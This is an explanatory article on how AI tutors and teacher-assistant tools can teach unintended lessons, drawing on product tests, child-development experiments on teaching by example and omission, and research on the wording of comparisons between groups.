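# How AI Tutors Can Teach Harmful Lessons They Did Not Intend

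## What an unintended lesson is and why AI tutors raise the problem

An AI tutor uses a language model, software that generates text one likely word after another, to explain things, set tasks or answer questions for a learner. The term covers both school products and general assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini when a pupil uses them for homework help. Buyers and parents tend to judge a tutor by whether its explanations are correct, but learners also pick up ideas that the lesson never states. They guess a rule from the examples, form a sense of what is normal, and infer who the teacher seems to think is good at what. A correct and well-meant explanation can therefore leave a child with a belief that nobody wanted to teach.

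In August 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for children, published a risk assessment of AI teacher assistants, which draft lesson plans, worksheets and reports for teachers. It tested Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated the category "Moderate Risk". One test used the debunked claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. According to the California School Boards Association's summary, *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*, neither Khanmigo nor MagicSchool pointed out that the claim was false. Their output proposed lessons on how economic conditions might connect to Haitians' survival strategies and food insecurity. Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* also mentions the failure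 to debunk the story. Common Sense Media's product page, *AI Teacher Assistants*, leaves out the Haitian example and makes the more general criticism that the tools "can present single-sided viewpoints as fact".

Suppose a teacher used one of those plans with a class of twelve-year-olds. The intended lesson is what the author of the content wants the learner to believe or do afterwards. Here, it was presumably that people with little money find ways to get by. The takeaway is what a pupil actually believes or does afterwards, whether or not anyone said it. A pupil in this class could easily go home believing that Haitians in Ohio ate pets because they were hungry. That would be an unintended lesson, a takeaway that the author neither wanted nor stated.

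The pupil learns the unintended lesson through implicature, which is what a listener infers from how or why something was said, beyond its literal meaning. People do not normally explain the causes of an event that never happened, so a child who hears a teacher discuss why hungry newcomers might eat pets reasonably concludes that some of them did.

When a machine writes the plan, it is less clear who the author is. The teacher who typed the request and the company that wrote the product's instructions each intended something, but neither chose the sentences. Nobody knows how many pupils would draw the conclusion about Haitians, because the test examined only the text that the products generated. It is therefore a prediction, though a fairly safe one, that pupils would learn this unintended lesson.

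### Other ways a lesson can go wrong

A fact-checker can find and correct factual errors by going through a text line by line. The Haitian lesson might pass this check, because its harm comes from a sentence the plan leaves out. Hardship does lead to food insecurity, and every sentence in the plan may be true.

A teacher who sees an openly harmful answer will recognise it at once and stop. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that when testers asked MagicSchool for a picture of a "thug", it produced religious images of Jesus. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Prothero that subtler problems are potentially more worrying because teachers find them harder to catch.

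A lesson that has no effect is different from one that backfires. A backfire effect, which health researchers call iatrogenic harm, is a measured change in the opposite direction to the one intended. An anti-smoking talk has backfired if pupils smoke more than they would have without it, but not if they smoke the same amount. Researchers dispute how often factual corrections backfire. An unintended lesson can occur without any backfire. For example, the twelve-year-old may learn what the teacher wanted about poverty and, at the same time, something false about Haitians.

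Some unintended lessons are invisible in any single piece of text. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test of behaviour plans from the same assessment. The researchers gave Gemini and MagicSchool one prompt about an aggressive student who struggled with reading, and ran it 50 times with names that Americans associate with white children and 50 times with names they associate with Black children. For "Annie", Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha", it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression. The plan for "Kareem" mentioned neither positive reinforcement nor any response to aggression. Torney told Prothero that the plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" one at a time, and that he saw the difference only when he compared the two full samples.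 Here the teacher is the learner at risk, because a year of reading such plans could shape their idea of which children need patience.

Google and MagicSchool both told Chalkbeat that they could not replicate this finding, although Google switched off its shortcut for generating behaviour strategies while it did more testing. Three quoted plans cannot settle the disagreement, because a language model gives somewhat different text each time it runs. Doing so would require comparing both sides' full sets of outputs.

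### What changes when the teacher is an AI

An editor, and often a committee, checks a textbook paragraph before any pupil reads it. Thousands of pupils then read the same words, so there is a fair chance that someone will complain if the paragraph is bad. An AI tutor generates its reply seconds before the pupil reads it, and perhaps no other pupil will ever see it. When a child asks a chatbot a question at home, no one checks the reply first. With AI teacher assistants, a teacher can review the material before pupils see it, but Common Sense Media found that many platforms make it too easy to send generated material to a classroom without review.

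Writing for one learner also hides harm that builds up over many passages, none of which is a mistake by itself. Torney gave Prothero the example of text-levelling tools, which rewrite a passage in simpler language. Any one simplified passage may help a struggling reader, but a reader who gets nothing else for a whole school year makes no progress towards the texts that classmates are reading.

AI tutors also see very little of what happens after they explain something. A human teacher who explains something badly may notice puzzled faces, odd homework the next day or a remark in the corridor. An AI tutor usually has only what the pupil types, and a pupil who is content with a wrong conclusion has no reason to mention it. Children often don't report problems to adults either. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found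 that 17% of those who used chatbots had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult. Children who pick up an unintended lesson are probably even less likely to tell anyone, because they generally haven't noticed that anything is wrong.

Trust makes this worse. In the same survey, only 35% of children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Ying Xu, who studies AI and children's learning at Harvard, told the organisation Children and Screens that children may come to over-trust AI as if it were a person they trusted. Xu doubts that a general warning is enough, because a child who knows that AI makes mistakes may still be unable to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

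Finally, an AI tutor can spread an unintended lesson to far more children than a teacher can. A teacher who always praises girls by comparing them with boys, for example, affects a few classes a year. In the survey, 40% of all the children surveyed named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, so a habit of wording in that one product reaches a large part of a generation. A developer who finds the habit can also change it for everyone at once, which a teacher-training college cannot do with teachers' habits.

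### How many children and schools use AI

The broadest figures on students' use of AI come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run every few years by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. In OECD countries, 46% of students use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. About one in five uses AI for schoolwork almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

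American surveys cover younger children and show how fast AI use has spread. Common Sense Media found that 81% of children aged 9 to 12 used AI in some form in March 2026, and that 85% of the AI users of all ages in its sample had used it for schoolwork. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), based on a youth panel that the research organisation RAND surveys repeatedly, reports that the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. Most of the increase came from school pupils rather than college students, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Estimates for teenagers vary with the date and the question. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) put the share who had used chatbots for schoolwork at just over half, while Common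 Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, found 70% using AI tools of any kind.

In that last survey, 68% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork used general assistants, and only 14% used dedicated tutors such as Khanmigo. Precautions that exist only in products described as tutors will therefore miss most of the tutoring.

Teachers use the technology too. In a 2024 survey cited in the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026), 37% of teachers used it for work tasks such as planning lessons. Testing has not kept pace. Schleicher (2026) points out in *PISA 2025* that few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine without clinical trials, but that education systems often introduce new technology with far less scrutiny. Adam Dubé, a learning scientist at McGill University, told Children and Screens that schools lack both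 the means and the support to evaluate such tools after buying them.

### How to read the evidence

The PISA results show why usage figures cannot establish how AI affects learners. Students who used AI to summarise texts, do preliminary research or draft assignments scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not, which is roughly a year of schooling. This is a correlation, meaning that AI use and lower scores occur together. Schleicher notes that struggling students may rely more on AI, in which case the weak results came first. The children's survey fits that explanation, since 56% of children who have trouble focusing on assignments used AI for schoolwork weekly, against 45% of the rest. A third factor, such as having nobody at home to ask, could also lead to both AI use and lower scores. In Thailand and Macao, students who drafted with AI every week or every day scored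 higher than their classmates, by 24 and 21 points respectively.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers assign lessons by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the lesson. But a trial can only show effects that its test measures. In a field experiment with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye, general-purpose AI tools raised performance on mathematics exercises by 48% in the short term, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. The OECD cautions that handing over the mental effort may weaken what students retain, so a score on exercises done with the tool is a poor measure of what they take away from the lesson.

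An imaginary trial makes the usual statistics easier to follow. A researcher gives 100 pupils the lesson about Haitians as the software drafted it, and gives another 100 a version that begins by stating that the pet story is false. A week later 30 pupils who had the original lesson believe the story, as do 20 who had the corrected one. (The researcher then puts everybody right.)

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. They are 30/70, or 0.43, for the original lesson and 20/80, or 0.25, for the corrected one. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Belief was 50% more common with the original lesson (30% compared with 20%), but readers often misread the odds ratio as meaning 70% more common. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages only when the outcome is rare.

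Another 200 pupils would give a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated trials. Here it runs from about 0.9 to 3.3. Because the range includes both 1, meaning no difference in the odds, and a tripling of the odds, the trial has not shown that the original lesson is either harmful or safe. With 1,000 pupils in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 2.1, and the harm would be clear.

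An effect size measures how big a difference is, and the odds ratio is one example. For test scores, researchers usually divide the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. If one group averages 65 and the other 60, with a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 0.25, and the average pupil in the better group outscores about 60% of the pupils in the other group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though even a small effect matters in a product with millions of users.

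Pupils in the same class talk to each other, so school researchers often run cluster trials, which randomly assign whole classes or schools. Classmates resemble one another, so each additional classmate adds less information than a stranger would. The effective sample size is the number of pupils divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the class size and *r* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between classes. With 1,000 pupils in classes of 25 and an *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the trial provides about as much information as one with 294 independent pupils. An analysis that ignores this produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

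### The order of work

Trials take months and a tutor writes new text all day, so most of the protection has to come before a trial. The developer first predicts what a pupil would have to assume for the lesson to make sense. For the Haitian plan, the pupil would have to assume that the story was true. The lesson is then drafted so that its opening sentence says the claim is false, before any discussion of poverty. Since nobody can draft every reply in advance, the developer also builds in a check that looks for the likely inference before the pupil sees the text. The last step is a test on learners. Benchmarks that grade a tutor's replies for safety cannot replace this test, because they examine the text without measuring what children infer from it. A researcher can ask pupils whether the story was true, and can also ask about something the lesson never covered, such as what a Haitian family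 that has just moved in next door probably eats for dinner.

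## Predicting what rule a learner will draw from a set of examples

Lessons about conduct, and many lessons in mathematics and grammar, teach a rule by giving a few examples, but a few examples always fit more than one rule. A child who hears about two Alsatians that bit joggers could conclude that Alsatians are dangerous, or that jogging near dogs is. Psychologists can explain fairly well how people choose between such rules. Before any child sees a lesson, a developer can use that explanation to predict which rule children will draw from it.

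The account is Bayesian, meaning it describes learning as a change in how probable each idea seems. The learner starts with some candidate rules. Each rule has a prior, which is how probable the learner thinks it is before the lesson, and a likelihood, which is how probable the examples would be if the rule were right. Multiplying the two gives the rule's score. Dividing that score by the total of all the rules' scores gives the posterior, which is how probable the learner thinks the rule is after the lesson.

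### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose an AI tutor is teaching a seven-year-old girl which people she should tell her parents about. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The intended rule is "anyone who asks you to keep a secret from your parents", which covers 20 situations she might meet, involving coaches, relatives, neighbours and strangers. In each of the tutor's three examples, an unknown man in a car asks a child to keep a secret. The examples also fit a narrower rule, "an unknown man in a car who asks this", which covers only 4 situations. Before the lesson, the girl gives the intended rule a probability of 0.7 and the narrower one 0.3.

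Her conclusion depends on how she thinks the tutor chose the examples. She might think the tutor picked three events at random from everything that can happen to a child, then told her which ones to report. In that case, because both rules require reporting all three, the examples favour neither, and the probability of the intended rule stays at 70%.

She might instead assume that the three examples were drawn at random from the situations the rule covers, with repeats allowed. Each situation then has a 1 in 4 chance of being drawn under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the intended one. For three draws, the likelihoods are 1/64 and 1/8,000. Multiplying by the priors gives scores of about 0.0047 for the narrow rule and 0.00009 for the intended one, so the probability of the intended rule falls to about 2%. If the tutor had meant the rule to apply to anyone, it would be a strange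 coincidence that every example was a man in a car.

### How a learner reasons about a teacher

Pupils rarely think that their examples came out of a hat. They assume that a teacher picked them on purpose to show the rule, which is the assumption called pedagogical sampling. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, give a formula for how a helpful teacher picks:

*P*ₜ(*d* | *h*) = *P*ₗ(*h* | *d*)ᵅ ÷ Σ *P*ₗ(*h* | *d′*)ᵅ

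Here *h* is the rule the teacher has in mind and *d* is a set of examples. The left side is the probability that the teacher shows that set. On the right, *P*ₗ(*h* | *d*) is how probable the learner would find the rule after seeing the set, and the sum adds up the same quantity for every set the teacher could have shown. The more a set would convince the learner of the right rule, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The exponent α controls how selective the teacher is. At 0 the teacher picks at random, at 1 the probability of picking a set is proportional to how convincing it is, and at very high values the teacher almost always picks the most convincing one.

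In their example, a teacher wants to explain "even numbers" and can show either {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. Both sets contain only even numbers, and a random draw with repeats allowed is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw {2, 2, 2} would probably conclude that "even numbers" means the number 2. A helpful teacher therefore chooses {2, 18, 202}, which rules out that conclusion. This set still fits some unlikely rules, such as "numbers that end in 2 or 8", which adding a 4 would rule out.

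A learner who expects a teacher to choose examples this way can use the teacher's probability of choosing each example as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) describes the calculation as a loop. It starts with what a learner would conclude if the examples had come by chance, works out what a teacher would show that learner, and then updates the learner's conclusion. Each further round strengthens the conclusion.

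In the invented case, a tutor teaching the intended rule could choose from 8,000 sequences of three examples. Only 64 consist entirely of men in cars, and any of the other 7,936 would have ruled out the narrow rival rule. The girl can reasonably conclude that a tutor who used none of those meant the narrow rule. The table gives the probability of the intended rule at each point. The last column uses one round of the loop with α set to 1, and a second round would lower the probability for three examples to about 0.02%.

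| Examples given | Came by chance | Drawn from the rule | Chosen by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One man in a car | 70% | 32% | 26% |
| Two men in cars | 70% | 9% | 6% |
| Three men in cars | 70% | 2% | 1% |
| Three men in cars and one adult she knows | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More examples of the same kind make the lesson worse, although a developer might add them to be thorough. One example of an adult the child knows corrects it, because the rival rule could never produce that example, so its likelihood falls to zero whatever its prior was. A real child would consider more than two rules. If the known adult is her uncle, she may still think the rule applies only to men.

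The formula describes an ideal teacher, but people behave somewhat like one. In an online experiment with 60 adults, Ho and colleagues asked some to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where the goal was. Those showing a partner more often took a route that ruled out the other possible goals, on average in 1.8 of 3 trials compared with 1.1 for the others. In another experiment with 60 adults, some coloured tiles lost them points and others were safe. People asked to show which tiles were safe visited a wider mix of safe colours and retraced their steps far more often. A standard learning program that did not take teaching into account estimated the tiles' values more accurately from those roundabout routes than from efficient ones. Varied examples can therefore help even a learner that does not assume a teacher chose them.

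Children also treat a teacher's examples differently from their own. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) describes an experiment on word learning by the psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum. When a teacher applied a new word to three identical objects, children tended to use it only for objects that matched exactly. When the children picked three identical objects themselves, they attributed the similarity to coincidence and used the word more broadly. If an AI tutor always picks the examples, learners will therefore probably interpret them narrowly.

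### What children infer from what a teacher leaves out

Under pedagogical sampling, a learner can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. If a toy did four things, a helpful teacher who knew this would show all four, so a child who sees only one can conclude that there is only one. Laura Schulz, a cognitive scientist at MIT who worked on the toy experiments, described the child's reasoning to MIT News as "Well that's probably all there is".

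Bonawitz and colleagues tested this with 85 children aged 4 and 5 in a science museum. They built a toy out of coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a child's reversed reflection. One group of 25 watched an adult say she would show them how her toy worked and then make it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then said she had to stop and deal with something else. For a third group, the adult appeared to have just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. The adult then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

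Children in the first group found an average of 0.7 of the three remaining functions, compared with 1.15 to 1.3 in the other groups. They also tried fewer kinds of action (4.0, against 5.3 to 6.2) and spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children saw the same friendly adult give the same demonstration, and differed only in having a reason to think she had not finished. The invitation to figure out the toy did not remove the effect, which suggests that a tutor cannot undo a misleadingly short list by ending with "Feel free to explore further!"

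A second experiment, with 64 children of about the same age, showed that a lesson can limit what a child discovers even when it is addressed to someone else. Children who overheard an adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 of the remaining functions, close to the 0.5 found by children whom she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.3. Bonawitz and colleagues explain the difference by what the pupil already knows. A lesson for another four-year-old probably covers enough for the child overhearing it, but a lesson for a parent may skip things that the parent knows or does not care about. They could not entirely rule out that children paid less attention when a parent was the pupil, although those children learned the squeak equally well. An answer that an AI tutor writes for one pupil may therefore mislead a sibling or classmate who also reads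 it.

If the tutor in the invented case described three warning signs and stopped, a child who reasoned like these preschoolers would conclude that there were only three, so a fourth sign that the tutor never mentioned would look harmless.

### When teaching does not narrow exploration

Zsoldos and Király asked whether the narrowing comes from teaching in general or from demonstrations. They gave a new toy with four functions to 148 Hungarian preschoolers aged 4 to 6. In one group, an adult demonstrated one function and said that this was how to play with the toy. In a second, children explored until they found a function themselves, and the adult then took the toy away and made the same remark. A third group saw a demonstration without the remark, a fourth discovered a function without the remark, and a fifth just played.

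Children who saw the demonstration and heard the remark then tried 4.4 kinds of action. Those who made the discovery themselves and then heard the remark tried 5.8, fairly close to the 6.1 and 6.2 in the groups that did not hear it. The remark still directed attention, since children who heard it spent about half their playing time on the function in question, whether or not they had found it themselves. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other, provided that the child finds the evidence.

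Their results support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. When they pooled the groups, children who had heard the remark tried fewer kinds of action than those who had not (5.1 against 6.1). The discovery-and-remark group did not differ significantly from the children who simply played, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.3 fewer kinds of action to 0.7 more, so a sizeable narrowing remains possible. They also replaced ten children in the discovery groups who would not or could not find a function, which may have left those groups with children who were keener to explore. The safest reading is that letting a pupil find the first example reduces the narrowing and may remove it.

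A tutor often has to demonstrate a method, and a few extra words may be enough to keep learners from treating it as the only one. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* (Burdett, Dean and Ronfard, 2017) describes an experiment by Kittredge, Klahr and Fisher in which children searched a model forest for hidden animals. Children who were shown one way to search relied on it and found fewer animals than children who had no instruction. Another group saw the same method, but the adult added that "there could be lots of other ways to find animals". These children used the method, went beyond it, and found as many animals as the uninstructed children.

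In the toy experiment, the general invitation to explore left the children free to believe that they had already seen everything. The added clause directly contradicts that belief. The wording comes from a single conference paper, so a developer should test it before relying on it, but adding it takes almost no effort.

### Whether children notice that a teacher has left something out

A child who could spot an incomplete lesson would have some protection against it. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes 2014 experiments on this by Hyowon Gweon, Schulz and colleagues. Children aged 6 and 7 first explored a toy until they knew everything it did. Some had a toy with four functions, and others had a nearly identical toy with one. A puppet teacher then showed another puppet a single function, in the same way for both toys. Children who knew he had left out three functions rated him much less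 helpful. In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy. Children who knew he had left out functions before explored the new toy more thoroughly than children who had seen him teach completely.

Younger children find it harder to judge when a teacher has shown too little. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) had each child rate two puppet teachers on a scale from 0 to 20. The complete teacher showed a toy's only function, while the incomplete teacher showed just one of a toy's four functions. The 28 children aged 6 and 7 gave the complete teacher 15.3 on average and the incomplete one 8.3, whichever they saw first. Among the 64 children aged 4 and 5, ratings depended on the order. Five-year-olds who saw the complete teacher first gave the incomplete one 10.3 on average, but those who saw the incomplete teacher first gave him 15.9, slightly more than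 they later gave the complete one. Four-year-olds showed much the same pattern.

Gweon and Asaba had excluded 34 other children of this age because they did not rate a teacher who named objects correctly above one who named them wrongly. Including them did not change the pattern. Another 18 children first saw a teacher who only named objects correctly, but this did not help them rate the incomplete teacher lower. However, when 32 four-year-olds saw both the complete and the incomplete teacher and then had to choose the better one, 72% chose the complete teacher. Young children apparently care about completeness but have trouble imagining a fuller lesson unless they have seen one.

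Even the older children's skill offers little protection in an ordinary lesson. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) point out in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* that the children in these experiments already knew what the toy could do. A pupil who asks a tutor about an unfamiliar subject lacks that kind of knowledge, and so cannot tell what the tutor has left out.

Bernard and colleagues studied children who could not check whether what they heard was true. In their first study, with 225 children aged 4 to 11, one puppet said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur" and another said that a dibleur was a bird. Even the four-year-olds preferred to learn from the second puppet. They switched to the first puppet when the second made plainly false claims. In a second study, with 159 children, the children thought that speakers who gave more information knew more.

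Language models produce long and specific answers on almost any subject, so children may assume they know a great deal. This extrapolates from studies with puppets, but if it holds, children will be even more likely to treat what a tutor leaves out as unimportant. Making every answer longer is a poor remedy. MIT News also mentions a study by Gweon and Schulz in which children preferred teachers who skipped what the children already knew or could work out.

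### Copying steps that do nothing

A procedure is also an example, and a learner has to decide which of its steps matter. Psychologists call it over-imitation when a learner copies steps that visibly do nothing. In the standard experiment, an adult takes a toy out of a transparent box, but first needlessly slides bolts and pokes a stick into a hole that leads nowhere. Many children then copy every step.

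How an adult introduces a procedure affects how much of it children copy. Burdett and colleagues report that children are more likely to reproduce unnecessary actions after "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". They attribute this finding to Clegg and Legare's study of children making necklaces, in which one useless step was touching a bead to the forehead before threading it. But that study seems to have compared "Everyone always does it this way" with "I am going to make a necklace". Clegg's thesis, *The Art of Convention* (2013), set out the task and gives these as the planned sentences, and *Developmental changes in the influence of conventional and instrumental cues on over-imitation* (Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan, 2016) gives almost the same wording for the study itself.

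Moraru and colleagues also describe a pegboard experiment in which "She always does it this way" led to more copying than "She gets pegs up". Researchers were therefore comparing presenting a procedure as a custom with stating its purpose. A custom raises copying even when only one person follows it. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, whose title gives its result, comes closest to a pure comparison of "we" and "she". In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Children's Imitative Flexibility*, Clegg and Legare studied 142 children aged 6 to 8 and found that they copied customary tasks more faithfully than practical ones in both the United States and Vanuatu, so the effect is not limited to Western classrooms.

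Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. Moraru and colleagues showed the box with the useless bolts to 185 children aged 3 to 6 at Edinburgh Zoo. Some children heard that they would be shown "how to get the toy out", and others "one way to get the toy out". The "how to" group copied 2.5 of the five useless steps on average, and the "one way" group copied 2.1. But some children in the "one way" group also heard that they could do it however they wanted, or that some of the steps had been silly. Those who heard only "one way" averaged 2.4, so the phrase by itself changed little overall.

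Three-year-olds largely dropped the useless steps after hearing "one way", but older children kept copying them. Moraru and colleagues suggest that older children may care more about doing things the accepted way, or about being like the adult. Even children who were warned about silly steps still copied an average of 1.9 useless steps, perhaps because the adult never said which steps she meant.

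Explaining the purpose of an action looks more promising. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) suggests that a visible practical goal may reduce over-imitation because the child can judge each step against it. If a tutor solves 3*x* + 6 = 12 and says "we always subtract first", a pupil may learn that dividing first is a mistake, although it gives *x* + 2 = 4 and the same answer. If the tutor explains that it subtracts 6 to leave the *x* term by itself, the pupil has a reason to think another route might also work. Phrases like "we always" are useful in first aid or laboratory safety, where a tutor wants every step copied in order.

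### A rule for drafting examples

Before writing any examples, the developer writes down the intended rule and the rival rules a pupil might plausibly prefer. The developer then varies everything in the examples except what matters to the rule, adds a near miss that falls just outside it, and says whether the list of examples is complete.

Varying the examples eliminates rival rules that are narrower than the intended one. In the secrets lesson, only the request to hide something from the girl's parents should stay the same. A swimming coach could give her a present and ask her not to mention it at home, an older cousin could show her a game that she must not tell her parents about, and a woman she doesn't know could write to her online and ask her to keep it secret from them. These examples differ in the person's age and sex, the place, and how well the girl knows the person, and they take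 no more space than three examples about men in cars.

A near miss is a case that resembles the examples but falls outside the rule, and it eliminates rival rules that are too broad. A child who hears about the coach, the cousin and the stranger might conclude that she should report any adult who is friendly to her. The tutor could add a coach who gives everyone on the team a medal in front of their parents, and explain that the rule does not apply because nobody has asked for a secret. None of the experiments above tested near misses, so the support for using them comes from the Bayesian argument. A near miss can also teach something unintended, such as that this coach is safe, so the tutor should explain only why the rule does not apply, without vouching for the person.

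Looking for near misses sometimes exposes a fault in the rule. Suppose an aunt asks the girl not to tell her father about his birthday present until Saturday. The aunt is asking her to keep a secret from a parent, so under the rule as written the girl should report her. The developer probably wants an exception for surprises that everyone will soon know about, and it is better to add it while drafting than after a child has run into the problem.

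The last part of the rule covers cases the tutor's list doesn't mention. If the list is incomplete, the tutor should add a sentence such as "Other people might ask this too, and you should tell your parents about them as well." If the list is complete, the tutor should say so, because the child's inference that nothing else belongs on it is then correct and useful. For example, telling a child "These are the only two buttons you need" saves them from searching for a third.

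### Where the predictions become unreliable

The percentages in the worked case depend on numbers that a developer has to guess. If the girl's parents had already talked to her about secrets, her prior for the intended rule might be 95%, and three examples of men in cars, if she assumed they were drawn from the rule, would lower it to 13% instead of 2%. With the original prior, a rival rule that covered 10 situations instead of 4 would lower it to 23%. The examples make the intended rule less probable in each case, but the size of the drop varies a lot. The model also considers only the rules on the developer's list, so it cannot predict the conclusion of a pupil who brings a rule that no adult thought of, perhaps from a film or a frightening story at school.

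Whether a lesson is complete also depends on what the learner already knows. The preschoolers who overheard a lesson meant for their parent did not assume it covered everything they needed. An AI tutor often has little information about the person typing, and may write an answer for an adult when the reader is nine. The child could then miss something the tutor assumed they knew or, like the preschoolers, decide the answer was meant for someone else.

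The effects of age are mixed. Older preschoolers in the Hungarian study explored more, and six-year-olds are better than four-year-olds at noticing omissions, but older children tested at the zoo copied more useless steps after hearing "one way". Most of this evidence comes from children under 8 playing with toys and boxes, so applying it to a teenager reading about alcohol or consent is a large extrapolation.

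Finally, pedagogical sampling applies only when the learner believes the teacher is knowledgeable, helpful and free to finish the lesson. The six-year-olds who had caught a teacher leaving things out stopped assuming that his next lesson was complete. A pupil who distrusts an AI tutor may likewise read less into its choice of examples, and may also ignore a correct warning. None of these experiments replaced the adult with a chatbot. Whether language models choose examples as a good teacher would is covered in the section on building the check into the tutor. For now, a developer can use the pedagogical sampling model to judge which of two drafts is more likely to mislead, but not to forecast how many pupils will be misled.

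## Wording comparisons and statements about groups

Learners draw conclusions from a teacher's wording, just as they do from a teacher's examples, because the teacher could have chosen differently. "Girls are as good as boys at math" and "Boys are as good as girls at math" both mean that the two groups are equally good, but a pupil who hears the first can conclude that boys are the standard.

Subject-complement statements are comparisons of the form "X are as good as Y", which make Y the standard. Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, explain this effect with comparisons unrelated to ability. "Zebras are like horses" sounds natural and "Horses are like zebras" sounds odd, because people think of the horse as the more typical animal. People also prefer "The bicycle is near the building" and "The child met the President" to the reversed versions, because the building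 is bigger and stays put, and the President is more famous. Because of this habit, listeners who are told only that "Zum is like Gax" infer that Gax is more typical and important.

When the comparison is about ability, the obvious standard is whoever people usually think of as skilled. Chestnut and Markman predicted that readers would also credit the standard with talent rather than practice, because people, at least in Western cultures, tend to explain what others do by their inner qualities. If two pupils get the same mark and one is gifted, the other must have worked harder. A girl could take the sentence to mean that she can keep up with boys by working harder to make up for having less talent.

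### What adults concluded from a report of equal scores

To test this, Chestnut and Markman gave American adults a short summary of a real study that had found no difference between girls' and boys' mathematics scores among about seven million pupils. The summary said three times that the sexes did equally well, and only the wording of those three statements varied. Each person then said either which sex is naturally more skilled at mathematics or which has to work harder at it. Saying that girls have to work harder counted as favouring boys. A second experiment did the same for verbal ability, where the stereotype favours girls. Each experiment had 640 participants, 128 per wording.

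| What people read | Mathematics: favoured boys | Verbal ability: favoured girls |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

People who read the usual sentence, that girls do as well as boys, favoured boys about as often as people who had read nothing. The rise from 67% to 71% could easily be chance (odds ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.05), so the sentence did not strictly backfire, but it did not reduce the preference for boys either. Reversing the sentence to say that boys do as well as girls changed the answers greatly, but for mathematics it went too far, and most people then thought girls were more talented. When both groups were in the subject, the answers on mathematics were close to even, whichever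 group came first.

People held these beliefs less firmly than the percentages suggest. They could not answer "neither", so even those who thought the sexes equal had to pick one. Chestnut and Markman also asked how confident people were, and combined the two answers on a scale from −100 (certain it is girls) to 100 (certain it is boys). The averages were mild, at 16 after "girls do as well as boys" and −21 after "boys do as well as girls". Some people may also have been reporting what they thought the writer believed. That would still be a problem for an AI tutor, because a girl could learn from its wording that it believes boys are more talented, even if its developer never intended this.

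Asking reviewers whether such a sentence is biased will not reveal the problem. In a third experiment, 384 adults rated single sentences from −100 (definitely not biased against the first group named) to 100 (definitely biased). "Girls do just as well as boys at math" and its reverse averaged −44, which is closer to biased than the −71 for "girls and boys do equally well" but still well on the unbiased side.

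### Teaching children a stereotype they did not have

Adults already know the stereotype about boys and mathematics, so the sentence might only remind them of it. Chestnut, Zhang and Markman (2021), in *Just as good*, tested whether the wording could create a new belief. They gave 288 adults sentences about invented abilities, such as "Girls are as good as boys at trewting", and gave 337 children aged 7 to 11 sentences about ordinary skills with no strong stereotype. Both adults and children inferred that the group named at the end of the sentence was naturally better.

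Young (2021), in *Saying that girls are "just as good" as boys at maths*, describes the children's version, in which puppets told the children about boys and girls on their planet who whistled, hopped on one foot, did handstands and snapped their fingers. The seven-year-olds made the same inferences as the eleven-year-olds. When the puppets said that boys and girls were equally good at something, the children favoured neither.

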